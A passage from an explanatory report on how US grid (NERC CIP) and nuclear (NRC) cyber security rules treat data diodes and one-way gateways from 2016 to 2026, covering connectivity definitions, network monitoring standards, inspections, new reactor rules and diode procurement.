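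| Subject | With the firewall | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic security perimeter (CIP-005) | Applies | Applies |
| Allowing only necessary traffic through the perimeter (CIP-005) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Controls on remote users, such as multi-factor login (CIP-005) | Apply | Do not apply |
| Training, background checks and approval of staff access (CIP-004) | Apply | Do not apply |
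| Physical access (CIP-006) | Entry controls, alarms, logs and visitor escorts | Procedures to restrict access |
| Closing unneeded network ports (CIP-007) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Security patches and protection from malicious code (CIP-007) | Apply | Apply |
| Incident response and recovery plans (CIP-008 and CIP-009) | Apply | Apply |
| Configuration changes and portable devices (CIP-010) | Apply | Apply |
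| Protecting sensitive information (CIP-011) | Applies | Applies |

The plant can drop requirements from four of the eight standards from CIP-004 to CIP-011. CIP-004 shrinks the most, to little more than reminding staff about good security practice.

Waterfall's argument that one-way links justify fewer "secondary protective measures" is therefore a fair description of version 5. The plant keeps its medium rating after installing a diode, so Owl's 2021 claim that diodes keep equipment from being classed as critical does not fit the new standards. The plant also still needs patches, incident plans and records of configuration changes, so a diode does not remove most of the compliance work.

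Version 5 fixed the worst fault of the old exemption, which removed every control at once. But it still exempts medium-impact systems without external connectivity from some controls that have nothing to do with remote access, such as background checks and logging who enters the control room. FERC acknowledged in 2023 that these systems "remain vulnerable to insider threats and supply chain attacks".

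If the plant receives its generating instructions over a serial line because the gateway blocks them, some people would say the line restores the connectivity the gateway removed.

### Does a serial link break connectivity?

Many substations have protective relays, which trip a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. Some older relays communicate only over a serial line. An engineer in a distant office can still log in to one if the company's IP network carries the request to the substation, where a converter passes it to the relay's serial port.

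The definition could be read to mean that the relay has no external routable connectivity, because its own connection is serial. It could also be read to include the relay, because the engineer can reach it from outside over a two-way IP connection that covers nearly the whole distance. Alrich (2016) recalls "a lot of controversy" over the term in 2015, when companies were preparing for version 5. Alrich (2017) considered serial devices connected to a multiplexer, which combines several communication lines. He wrote that whether these devices had external routable connectivity depended on what the multiplexer did with the traffic, for example whether it only converted the traffic and sent it on.

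Protocol conversion alone offers little protection. If the converter forwards whatever it receives, an attacker on the office network can send the relay the same commands as an engineer. The change of protocol may defeat a tool that works only over IP, but it does not stop an attacker who knows how to operate the relay. A data diode in the same place would block commands from both the attacker and the engineer.

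Because of this dispute, companies that wanted to claim a substation had no external connectivity could either install a diode and lose remote control, or keep a serial converter and argue with the auditor. The converter was cheaper and more useful, which may help explain why only four of the transmission companies in Jensen's informal 2021 discussion had installed a diode in a substation.

### Low-impact sites from 2016 to 2026

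The argument was harder to settle at low-impact sites, for which NERC had proposed a separate definition. It defined "low impact external routable connectivity" as "direct" access by a user, or a "direct" connection between devices, from outside the site over a two-way routable connection. A site with this connectivity needed an access point that allowed only necessary traffic in and out.

FERC asked what "direct" meant. NERC's guidance contained a diagram of a "layer 7 application layer break", which seemed to allow a setup in which a user logged in to an intermediate computer and through it reached the low-impact system. Because the user would not be connecting directly, the company might not need the access point. NERC answered that "direct" meant without a security break, and that an intermediate computer that let the user straight through did not provide a sufficient one.

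The Southwest Power Pool Regional Entity, then a NERC regional body, told FERC that companies poorly understood the idea. Some believed a security gateway appliance counted as a break. The regional body disagreed because the appliance did not maintain two independent conversations, one with the user and one with the equipment. It also warned of "pivot attacks", in which an intruder takes over an intermediate machine and uses it to reach the next one. ITC, a transmission company, replied that the diagram was only an example in non-binding guidance.

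In Order 822, issued in January 2016, FERC decided that a security break had to be "complete", meaning that it prevented the outside device from reaching the low-impact system. FERC gave NERC a year from the order's effective date to clarify the definition. A unidirectional gateway easily meets this requirement because its two proxies run separate sessions and the link between them cannot carry anything back.

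NERC's drafters dropped the definition instead of repairing it. NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2016) records that they moved its exception for time-sensitive signals into the requirement and added "numerous examples" of acceptable access controls to the guidance. Under the resulting standard, CIP-003-7, a company has to control electronic access wherever a low-impact system communicates with a device outside the site and the traffic enters or leaves over a routable protocol. Because the standard no longer includes the word "bi-directional," it also covers a one-way stream of IP packets.

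After this change, a diode no longer exempts a low-impact site from the access requirement, but one of the reference models in the CIP-003-7 guidance shows a unidirectional gateway as a way to meet it. The engineering result is much the same, but the company now has to show an auditor that it has a control and that the control works, rather than declare that the requirement does not apply.

NERC has kept adding to the low-impact requirements since then. FERC approved CIP-003-9, which covers vendors' remote access, on 16 March 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). The standard took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body.

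On 19 March 2026, less than two weeks before that date, FERC approved the next two versions together. CIP-003-10 updates the standard for virtual computers. CIP-003-11 will replace it and adds controls against an attacker who strikes many small sites at once, a danger FERC had already raised when it approved version 4 in 2012. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), the text of Order 918, describes three additions:

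- Companies must authenticate remote users.
- They must protect passwords and other login information as it crosses the network.
- They must detect malicious communications to or between sites whose low-impact systems have external routable connectivity.

Two individual commenters thought this was too little. One, Tammer Haddad, criticised the standard as "detection-only" because it does not say what a company must do after detecting malicious traffic. FERC replied that companies already need a plan for responding to incidents at low-impact sites, and that NERC was working on better guidance.

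A diode would still save some work, because a site whose only outside link is an outward diode has no remote users to authenticate. The saving is small, though. FERC estimated that CIP-003-11 would cost a small company about $34,000, including three years of paperwork. A commercial diode can cost much more, so few small companies would buy one just to avoid these controls.

### The 2026 rewrite of the perimeter standard

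CIP-003-10 was one of 11 revised standards in Order 919. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that NERC revised them so that companies could safely run several virtual computers on one physical machine. Another of the 11, CIP-005-8, changes what an electronic security perimeter can be.

Until now, a company has controlled traffic at specific points on its network's border. CIP-005-8 also allows controls throughout the network that check each session separately, an approach known as "zero trust". NERC says a traditional border remains a valid option, so a company with a diode does not have to redesign anything.

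The requirement to allow only necessary traffic still applies to medium-impact systems only if they have external routable connectivity. NERC's drafters considered listing "physical isolation" as an example of how to comply, but left it out because an isolated system does not have to comply. A unidirectional gateway can therefore exempt a medium-impact plant from the traffic requirement, whereas a low-impact site can use one to meet the access requirement.

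External routable connectivity is also among the 18 definitions that NERC revised. An early draft of the change, in NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2021), replaced the ability to "access" a system with the ability to "communicate" with it, but kept "bi-directional". Under that draft, a system behind an outward diode would still have lacked external routable connectivity. The new verb would have mattered more for serial converters and intermediate computers, because a device can communicate with a system without anybody logging in to it.

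Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, lists 1 July 2028 as the date when CIP-003-10 and CIP-005-8 become enforceable. Companies may adopt the package early, on one of three dates between 6 and 18 months after Order 919 took effect. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) invited companies to advisory sessions on the new definitions and early adoption.

FERC was stricter about another exemption in the same package. NERC wanted to let a company skip a requirement that its equipment, such as a sealed device with few settings, could not carry out, and choose its own alternative without approval. FERC accepted this but objected that outside of audits, nobody would know how many exceptions companies were taking or why. It ordered NERC to set criteria, collect reports from companies and send the commission an anonymized annual summary. A company that drops requirements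 because it has a diode also needs no approval, and the order does not require it to report doing so.

### Monitoring inside the perimeter

Most CIP requirements on network traffic concern the network's border. Even there, CIP-005 requires companies to look for malicious communications only at control centres, so a medium-impact power plant did not have to, whether or not it had a diode. An intruder who got past the border could move between computers without anyone watching the traffic.

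In January 2022 FERC proposed to require internal network security monitoring for all high- and medium-impact systems. A company would record what normal traffic looks like, watch for unusual activity, and keep the records where an intruder could not easily erase them. FERC cited the SolarWinds attack as an example of what defenses at a network's border cannot stop. The attackers hid malicious code in legitimate software updates, which customers then installed themselves.

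No commenter entirely opposed the idea for high-impact systems, but several objected to including medium-impact systems without external connectivity. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity, argued that these systems pose little risk of intrusion. A group of trade associations said an attacker inside such a system has no path to the rest of the network. Others worried about the number of sites and a shortage of qualified staff.

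Idaho Power objected that requiring monitoring could make isolated sites less secure. Monitoring works best when a site can send its data to analysts elsewhere, so a company required to monitor an isolated site might connect it to the outside, which would expose it to remote attack for the first time.

FERC changed its proposal in response. Order 887, issued on 19 January 2023, required NERC to write a standard covering all high-impact systems, but only those medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity. FERC agreed that medium-impact systems without this connectivity are less vulnerable and that monitoring them would bring fewer immediate benefits. It still thought that monitoring every medium-impact system would improve security if companies could overcome the practical problems, and it gave NERC 12 months to study those problems. NERC also had to report how many systems the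 new standard would leave out.

This was a more favorable answer than FERC gave ITC, which had argued that its network of many small perimeters left little traffic worth monitoring. FERC rejected that argument because monitoring is "indifferent to the architecture to which it is applied". The same reasoning could apply to a plant behind a diode, because an infected laptop can spread malicious code between computers there just as it could behind a firewall.

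NERC responded with CIP-015-1, which follows the same division between connected and isolated systems. FERC approved it in June 2025 in Order 907, which took effect on 2 September 2025 (FERC, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, 2025). But FERC found the standard too narrow because it covered only traffic inside the electronic security perimeter. Systems that control or monitor access, such as login servers and the computers that control badge readers, are often outside it. An attacker who takes over a login server can enter the perimeter looking like a trusted user.

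FERC gave NERC 12 months from the effective date, until September 2026, to extend the standard to these systems. The trade associations asked for a study first, but FERC considered the threat well established. NERC's report on cyber incidents in 2024 listed three involving the bulk power system, two of which were attempts to compromise access systems outside the perimeter. Texas RE lists 1 October 2028 as the enforcement date for CIP-015-1 and shows CIP-015-2 replacing it a year later.

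The extension does not cover a medium-impact plant behind a diode, because FERC limited it to high-impact systems and connected medium-impact ones. This gives the plant's owner another reason to keep it isolated. That incentive is useful if the plant would otherwise rely on a firewall with badly written rules, but less so if its main danger is now an employee, a contractor's laptop or a tampered update, which internal monitoring is designed to detect.

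Idaho Power's objection is strong for a site with no outside link, but much weaker for one with a diode. A unidirectional gateway already sends readings out of the plant, and it could also send copies of network traffic or alerts to the same analysts without opening a way in. The analysts could not investigate or shut anything down remotely and would have to telephone the plant, but they would at least know that something was wrong. The definition of external routable connectivity puts a plant with a diode in the same category as a substation with no outside link, although only the plant could be monitored from a distance.

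## 2018 to 2026: nuclear rules, inspections and attacks after full implementation

Operating nuclear plants were due to have their full cyber security programmes in place by the end of 2017, when their isolation devices were about five years old. 10 CFR 73.54 has changed little since then. In 2021 the NRC refused to narrow it, but the agency has since written a second, more flexible rule for new reactors. The guidance for that rule treats a data diode as one of several options.

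### The petition to narrow the rule

In June 2014, NEI petitioned the NRC to limit 10 CFR 73.54 to systems needed to prevent core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, and to systems whose failure would cause a scram. The NRC denied the petition seven years later.

NEI mainly argued that the cyber security programme is part of the physical protection programme, which exists to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and that most assets on plants' lists could not directly cause either. It also complained that the NRC had added the broad wording to the final rule in 2009 without giving the public a chance to comment.

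The NRC replied that its 2006 proposal had already covered computer systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. It also rejected NEI's narrow reading of sabotage. An attacker may be able to use an asset that cannot damage the core to reach one that can. A plant also needs emergency communications to limit the harm from an attack, even though they cannot damage the core.

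The argument about routes is convincing for equipment that shares a network with a safety system but less convincing for a pager, and the NRC accepted that some devices like pagers might not need protection.

Fifteen of the 19 comments on the petition supported it, and two opposed it. One supporter suggested that, for shutdowns and similar disturbances, the rule should cover only attacks by outsiders from beyond the protected area, the guarded zone around the plant's main buildings. A good boundary device would then have met much of the rule for turbine equipment. The NRC refused because plants must also consider threats from inside. An opponent warned that a well-meaning employee could plug an infected drive into equipment behind an air gap.

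Two supporters wrote that existing measures, such as network isolation, already protected most digital equipment. The NRC answered that an asset needs no further controls if the plant's analysis shows that the existing ones are enough. An outward diode helps with that analysis but isn't enough on its own, because it closes only the wired route to an asset. The NRC recognises four other routes: physical access, the supply chain, portable media and wireless connections.

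NEI also argued that the first inspections showed the rule was too broad, because they had produced violations with "little to no safety significance". The NRC replied that it had not cited plants that made a good-faith effort, and that it had phased in the rule partly to find such mistakes early. It preferred to reduce the burden through guidance, such as the graded categories in NEI 13-10.

### Revised guidance and older plans

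The NRC published Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 5.71 on 3 February 2023. Gavrilas told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the staff had revised the guide partly because of a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Ten years earlier, Charles Brown had argued for one-way hardware before one of that committee's panels.

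The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the last public draft, gives other reasons for the revision. The staff wanted to include lessons from inspections and real attacks, cover the balance of plant, and reflect changes since 2010 in the federal catalogue of security controls. The draft does not list the direction of data flow as a reason. Like the 2010 guide, it combines a defensive architecture with a tailored set of controls.

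The revision may still have changed some details about diodes. The staff also drew on a series of security questions and answers, which includes entries titled "Deterministic Devices" and "Moving Data between Security Levels". The NRC shares the series only with people who need it for their work, so the public cannot check how the agency settled disputes over particular devices.

Most plants had based their plans on NEI's template, NEI 08-09, which was also due for an update. In October 2022, NEI presented its plan for drafting Revision 7, which it intended to submit for approval, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022). By 2026 the industry was discussing whether the revision was worth adopting, according to InfraShield (2026), a nuclear cyber security company that reported on an industry workshop.

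A plant has reason to hesitate before changing its plan, because the current one is a licence condition and the plant has already assessed hundreds of assets under it. The NRC's March 2026 inspection procedure refers to Revision 6 and its addenda but does not list Revision 7, so inspectors were still using the 2010 template.

Plants may also have an alternative to Revision 7. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) plans to publish a framework in early 2027 for new reactors and for existing plants making major digital upgrades. The framework could replace all or part of a programme based on NEI 08-09 or Regulatory Guide 5.71.

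### Three systems in one week

The NRC issued *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) on 24 March 2026 and made it effective from 1 January. Every three years, two regional inspectors and a specialist spend a week at each site. They choose three critical systems and have about 70 hours for the inspection.

The procedure has 11 required checks, so the team has just over six hours for each on average. One check covers the boundaries between defensive levels. The inspectors compare the plant's design with its approved plan and verify the physical and logical boundaries that control how data moves. One-way devices and firewalls are among the suggested samples, but the team doesn't have to choose either.

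An inspector can probably learn a good deal about one diode in six hours. They can find it on the network drawing, look at it in its cabinet, and check which side has the transmitter. They can also review the purchase records and any changes since the last visit, and check whether staff have patched the proxies.

Inspectors have the most difficulty establishing whether another cable bypasses the diode. Finding one requires tracing the connections from every asset on the protected side, which can take plant staff far longer than a week. Inspectors are also unlikely to open a sealed unit to examine its optics. They have to rely largely on plant and vendor records for both the cabling and the optics.

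Inspectors may also pay little attention to an old diode. Under the procedure, they should focus on changes to equipment and programmes, and a plant may not have touched its diode since 2012. If nothing has changed, they can look for newly discovered software flaws. That search could turn up problems in the proxies but not a stray cable.

Inspectors can verify that changes to a plant's cyber security plan have not made it less effective, but the minimum inspection does not include this check. If a plant amended its plan and replaced a diode with a firewall without the required NRC approval, an inspector who compared the equipment with the amended plan would find that they matched. The required review of equipment changes might still reveal the replacement, if the inspector chose that system.

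#### Tests on a virtual network

A plant can reduce the inspection to about 45 hours by running a realistic attack on a virtual copy of its network. NRC staff watch the test for up to 15 hours, at least 120 days before the site visit. If they consider it realistic and the plant does well, the results can replace several checks, including part of the boundary check.

Attacking a virtual copy of a plant's network can show inspectors how firewalls, monitoring software and staff respond together, which is hard to learn from documents. It is a poor way to check a diode, because the copy has no optical fibre. The people who build it have to assume that the real link carries data in only one direction and that the drawings show every connection, so the test cannot reveal a forgotten cable at the plant. Inspectors should therefore use some of their remaining time to look at the actual device.

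The public will learn little from these tests. Inspectors leave any weaknesses a plant finds this way out of their reports, because the NRC regards the tests as part of the plant's normal self-monitoring.

According to the procedure, plants separate their levels with "firewalls, air gaps, or deterministic devices". Like the NRC's 2017 account, this wording leaves it unclear how plants met the 2012 isolation deadline.

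### What the Wolf Creek intrusion shows

In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, for a hacking campaign against energy companies. According to the department, the campaign's second phase, from 2014 to 2017, included targeted phishing emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations. Some of the emails worked, and the attackers got into the business network of the Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, which runs a nuclear plant near Burlington, Kansas. The department said the computers on that network were not directly connected to industrial control equipment.

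The case shows that a capable foreign intelligence service was interested in a nuclear operator and could break into its office network. Nuclear plants isolate their control systems because they assume this will happen. The department did not accuse the attackers of reaching the plant's controls, which is consistent with the isolation having worked.

It is much weaker evidence that a diode stopped them. The department's account does not establish that they tried to cross from the business network to the plant, or what defenses they would have encountered. They may have wanted only information, or access they could use later. An air gap would have produced the same result, and a well-configured firewall might have too.

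Even with a diode, attackers who broke into the business network could read copied plant data, staff emails and maintenance schedules. They might then use that information to get an infected laptop or software update into the plant.

Reports to the NRC do not fill this gap. In June 2026 the NRC said that no plant had ever submitted a notification under 10 CFR 73.77, the rule on reporting cyber security events. Plants had instead reported incidents through the older systems for safety and security events, so the lack of notifications does not mean there were no attacks. The rule also covers only events that harmed, or could have harmed, safety, security or emergency functions, so an intrusion into an office network may not qualify. Even a complete set of reports might miss attacks that a diode blocked, because an attacker who finds no path into the plant may leave nothing to report.

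### A different starting point for new reactors

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for many reactor designs. A company that uses Part 53 can follow either 10 CFR 73.54 or a newer cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.110. The newer rule starts with two consequences that a cyber attack must not cause. One is a release of radioactive material that exceeds a dose limit outside the site. The other is the loss of security functions that protect the plant's nuclear material.

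The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (Regulatory Guide 5.96, 2026) describes an analysis in up to three stages. The company first considers whether an attack on the facility could lead to either consequence. If so, it identifies which functions an attacker would have to compromise, and then the technical steps needed to compromise the systems that support those functions. The company can stop once it has shown that an attack cannot cause either consequence.

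If a small reactor sheds its heat without pumps, valves or other computer-controlled equipment, its designer might show at the first stage that no cyber attack could cause a large release. The designer would then have to consider only the security systems. The company would still have to review later changes, because a new digital valve could invalidate the analysis.

This is close to what NEI wanted in 2014, when it asked the NRC to concentrate on equipment that could cause serious harm. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describe a wider move from "asset-focused" to "function-focused" cyber security. A company with a new design can use the approach from the start, while operating plants still have their lists of assets.

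The guides also differ on diodes. The 2010 guide called for one-way flow at two named boundaries, and one of its controls specified hardware. Regulatory Guide 5.96 advises designers to put the most critical systems at the highest security levels and protect them from lower ones. Its section on architecture mentions diodes once, as devices that "may be used" to limit how far a network extends. It refers readers to Regulatory Guide 5.71 for more advice, so a designer can still choose the older layout.

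Designers can also plan the boundaries before construction. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) groups the systems of one advanced reactor type into security zones according to the importance of their functions. It recommends that designers consider these zones as early as the system-level design. They can then avoid some of the kinds of unnecessary connections that operators of older plants had to find and remove.

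### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC proposed the security part of that revision in June 2026. Besides changes to guards and site access, the proposal has three main provisions on cyber security.

The first would let companies applying for new licences under the older Parts 50 and 52 choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and 10 CFR 73.110. The NRC released a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.96, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, for this purpose. Operating plants would stay under 10 CFR 73.54.

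The second is a further revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, which would remove about 19% of its controls. The NRC wants the guide to focus on safety and security and put less emphasis on general "cybersecurity hygiene". That shift seems unlikely to eliminate one-way boundaries, because they are part of a plant's basic design.

The third would abolish the separate cyber notifications that nobody has used and direct plants to the systems they already use to report safety and security events.

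The proposal would also relax a rule meant to keep information from getting out. Plants and reactor designers currently have to store and process safeguards information on standalone computers. The NRC would let authorised people view it from networked computers, using software that displays the information but keeps it on a protected system. The agency argues that standalone computers are a significant burden, especially for reactor designers, and that cyber security has matured since it wrote the rule. The change would replace physical isolation with software controls, which could stop a user from saving a file to an unapproved computer but not from photographing the screen.

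In the press release announcing the proposal, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). The NRC expects the whole package to save industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes are meant to save plant owners money and would make attacks easier. That criticism applies more to the cuts to armed guards than to the cyber provisions, which leave the operating plants' main rule and licence conditions in place.

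Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported that NRC staff explained the proposal at a public meeting in mid-July. The comment period ended on 27 July.

### Reactors that people run from elsewhere

Outward diodes suit today's nuclear plants because the operators work on site. Some companies want to run small reactors with fewer people and to monitor or control several from one place.

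Monitoring is the easier part. Honeywell's *Why SMR Cybersecurity Should Start Before the First Reactor Goes Online* recommends using diodes to send continuous readings from several small reactors to a central team. Honeywell sells industrial control and security products, but the recommendation is technically sound.

Even so, the central team could not investigate a problem or disconnect a computer over the link, as with any plant behind a diode. If the readings stopped, the team could not tell from the link alone whether the reactor, the software or the diode had failed. A two-way connection would solve these problems, but an attacker who took over the monitoring centre could use it to reach the reactors. Regulatory Guide 5.96 notes that a company may need to analyse whether such a centre creates new routes for an attack.

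An operator cannot control a reactor remotely through a boundary that only lets data out. Suppose one control centre runs five reactors in different towns, and an operator there wants to reduce the power of one. The operator can telephone someone on site, but if nobody is there, the command has to arrive over a network, and a diode would block it.

A designer could let the reactor's own computers make the decision. This removes most of the need for incoming commands, but people still have to deliver software updates and new instructions, and a mistake in the software could go uncorrected until a technician arrived. Alternatively, the designer could keep safety systems behind a diode that only lets data out, and allow remote control only of equipment that cannot cause a serious release. 10 CFR 73.110 seems well suited to this, because it bases the level of protection on the consequences of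 a cyberattack.

Regulatory Guide 5.96 allows remote access and control only if the company ensures that no wired or wireless route is available for any stage of an attack that could lead to a serious accident or a physical intrusion. This would be hard to demonstrate for a system that could cause a large release, because an attacker could send commands over the same link the operator uses.

NRC staff have acknowledged the problem, warning in slides on the future of cyber security inspections that remote access and autonomous operation "could jeopardize the current perimeter-based cybersecurity architecture". They are studying zero trust, which checks each session and is also permitted by NERC's new perimeter standard. The NRC has also published research on wireless technology in isolated networks. Zero trust could make a two-way link much safer than an ordinary firewall does, but it would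 still depend on software that people have to configure and patch correctly. Nuclear plants installed diodes largely to avoid that dependence.

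## How a diode product is accepted without a government approved list

The US government keeps a list of approved products for joining classified networks, but neither the NRC nor NERC keeps one for power plants. Each nuclear plant or utility decides for itself whether a data diode is good enough and records its reasons. An inspector or auditor usually sees those records only after the device is in use.

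### What the NRC and NERC approve

The NRC approves each nuclear plant's cyber security plan, but not the products a plant buys to carry it out. Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI's plan template describe what a boundary device must do. Neither includes a list of accepted products or a process for vendors to apply for approval.

The NRC does review some other equipment before plants buy it. A manufacturer of digital safety controls can submit a "topical report" on its platform, and a plant that later uses an approved platform has a shorter licensing review. *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a research report by NRC staff, explains that licensing reviews cover safety requirements, while the NRC checks cyber security through inspections. Approval of a safety platform therefore does not cover its cyber security.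 In 2011 the agency revised its guidance on safety computers to remove any suggestion that a licensing review tests whether a system can withstand a cyber attack.

NERC endorses guidance documents, and its *Compliance Guidance* page describes two kinds. Implementation guidance gives examples of how to meet a standard, and practice guides are for the staff who monitor and enforce compliance. An example may show a type of device, as the CIP-003-7 guidance does with a unidirectional gateway, but that does not certify any vendor's product.

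Owl Cyber Defense's *NERC CIP Compliance*, a sales brochure from June 2019, nevertheless describes the company's diodes as "Approved by NERC" for separating networks and sending data one way, and a later heading reads "NERC-Approved Data Diode Applications". Owl does not cite a certificate, a decision or a date. Instead, it lists requirements from CIP-005 and explains how its products satisfy each one. For example, CIP-005 requires outside routable connections to go through a controlled access point. Owl answers that a diode eliminates those connections, which is a sensible reading of the standard but is the vendor's own.

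The claim may come from CAN-0024, a notice about diodes that NERC issued to auditors in 2011. T&D World reported it under a headline that NERC "recognizes" the security of one-way communications. The notice covered diodes in general, and NERC had withdrawn it long before 2019.

NERC's *Guidelines for Using the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Trademarks and Copyrights* also restrict how vendors may use its name. A vendor may call a product "designed to" meet a standard or "compatible with" it, if that is true, but may not suggest that NERC endorses the product. The phrase "NERC-approved" would break the guidelines, though they are undated and Owl may have printed its brochure before NERC issued them. A buyer can learn little even from the permitted wording, because the guidelines do not provide for NERC to test the product first.

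The phrase "CIP compliant" is more common and almost as misleading. The CIP standards bind the companies that own and operate grid equipment, so a product cannot comply with them on its own. Alrich (2016) accepted that a vendor might say its product helps with a particular requirement, such as one on authentication, but considered this very different from calling the product compliant. A reader who worked for a vendor wanted to give copies of the post to salespeople and customers.

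### Buying a diode for a nuclear plant

Engineers replacing a unidirectional gateway that a nuclear plant installed in 2012 would first check what the plant's approved plan requires at that boundary. The requirement may have changed, because NEI loosened its template in 2017. In an addendum, NEI (2017) acknowledged that the template's ban on handshaking forced plants to use a diode at an inner boundary, and proposed removing the ban. Some plants needed two-way traffic between the main plant computer and safety equipment, and NEI argued that the safety equipment still benefited from the one-way boundary protecting that computer.

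NEI also wanted to exempt the phones and radios that security staff use to reach the local police, since a diode would block two-way conversation. It described all these changes as clarifications that would not make a plan less effective, so plants could adopt them under 10 CFR 50.54(p) after checking them against their own plans. But removing a control that had in effect required a diode is more than a clarification. A plant that adopted the addendum might now be able to put a firewall at an inner boundary, though a plan that names a diode there still requires one.

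Next, the engineers carry out a security impact analysis, which plants using NEI's template must do before changing a critical digital asset or its surroundings. Lee and colleagues describe five steps, taken from federal guidance:

1. Understand the change and the equipment it affects.
2. Look for vulnerabilities in the new equipment.
3. Judge which of them need fixing before installation.
4. Check whether the change weakens the plant's existing protections.
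5. Choose countermeasures.

For an off-the-shelf product, the second step may only require searching a national database of known flaws and running a scan, neither of which would reveal a hidden return path. The fourth step is more useful for a diode, because the plant may have left controls off many assets, assuming that nothing can get in through that link. Plants also commit to tracing the new system's connections to their endpoints, where practical, and to correcting any that are missing from the records. Replacing a diode is therefore a good opportunity to find a forgotten cable that bypasses it.

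The plant then applies the purchasing controls in Appendix E of the Nuclear Energy Institute's template. It has to check the vendor, set up a trusted delivery route, and require tamper-proof products or tamper-evident seals. The developer writes a security test plan, carries it out and documents the results. The plant reviews and approves the plan and the results. The tests should show that the delivered product meets its security requirements and contains no known malicious code or known vulnerabilities that a test could find.

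Before installation, the plant does its own testing, for example on a comparable device that is not connected to the working network. For a gateway, staff could copy a sample historian across and then try to send packets back from the receiving side. They could also use an optical power meter to check whether any light comes back through the fibre. These tests are cheap and would catch a unit built or connected incorrectly, but they would probably miss a return path that stays inactive until an attacker activates it. Finding one might require opening the unit, which would break the seal the plant asked for.

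After installation, the plant records the gateway's components and its most restrictive workable settings, and controls any changes to them. Under the original template, staff also check the gateway every 31 days for functions and network ports it does not need, and scan it for vulnerabilities at least every 92 days. NEI's 2017 addendum lets staff assess newly reported vulnerabilities on paper instead of scanning, because plants generally could not run meaningful automated scans on working equipment, and a scan might disrupt it.

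Appendix C of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 has comparable purchasing and testing controls for plants that based their plans on that guide. For plants using NEI's template, the 2017 addendum also proposed allowing an alternative control that mitigated the attack route in question, even if it protected less well than the original. If a vendor did not use tamper-evident seals, for example, a plant might argue that inspecting each delivery was enough.

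The NRC is usually the last to see the result, during a site inspection in which inspectors spend only a few hours on the boundary. Lee and colleagues point out that such a late review can be expensive, because a plant that discovers a cyber security problem after installation may have to add equipment or redesign the system. They suggest that the NRC's cyber security staff audit major upgrades while the plant is still writing requirements and dealing with its vendor, and they mention the use of a hardware data diode as a question staff could raise then. Their report does not set policy, and even an early audit would cover only one plant's project and would not certify a product for other plants.

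### When nuclear quality rules also apply

While the purchasing controls above guard against attackers, the quality-assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 apply to equipment that a plant relies on for safety. A manufacturer can build such equipment under a nuclear quality programme. Otherwise, the plant or a specialist company can buy an ordinary commercial part and "dedicate" it. To dedicate a part, engineers identify the characteristics it needs for its safety function, then verify them through tests, inspections of the manufacturer or the part's performance record. 10 CFR Part 21 defines this process and requires companies to report serious defects in such equipment.

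Most diodes probably do not need dedication. If a diode only copies readings from a plant computer to the business network, the reactor can shut down safely without it. That changes if the diode separates a safety system from ordinary equipment and the safety system's design depends on that separation. IEEE 603, the standard that NRC rules apply to many plants' safety systems, treats an isolation device on that boundary as part of the safety system. The plant must then show that the diode will work through the heat, vibration and electrical faults it could face, and that its failure would not stop the safety system from working.

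Dedication is more demanding than the usual checks on a cyber security purchase, but it is a check of reliability rather than security. Lee and colleagues note that engineers usually measure reliability by the time between failures and exclude failures caused deliberately. A diode could therefore pass every heat and vibration test and still contain malicious code in its proxy software. A plant that uses a diode for both safety and security has to do both sets of checks.

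### Buying a diode for a utility

A utility that buys a gateway for a medium-impact power plant follows CIP-013, the supply-chain standard. It must have a written plan for managing the risks of buying grid control systems and the systems that control or monitor access to them, which probably include a gateway on the perimeter. The plan has to cover six topics:

- how the vendor will report security incidents
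- how the vendor and the utility will coordinate their response
- how the vendor will tell the utility when its staff should lose access
- how the vendor will disclose known vulnerabilities
- how the utility will check that software is genuine and unaltered
- how both will control the vendor's remote access

An outward diode makes the last topic easier to address, because the vendor cannot log in to the protected side over the link. The vendor may still want remote access to the receiving software on the business side.

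CIP-013 does not set a standard that products must pass. The utility can send the vendor a questionnaire, rely on an outside audit, or do its own tests. NATF (2019) is guidance from the North American Transmission Forum, endorsed by NERC and its regional bodies, that explains how to use an audit. The utility asks for a report by an independent auditor, checks the auditor's qualifications, compares the report with the six topics, and records any further action needed. The endorsement covers this method, and the utility remains responsible for complying.

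The forum's list of useful security frameworks includes rules for credit card data and American health records. A vendor that follows these rules may protect its own computers well, but that does not show that its diode carries data only one way. The forum also says an auditor should understand supply-chain security in the electric industry, which should help with this problem.

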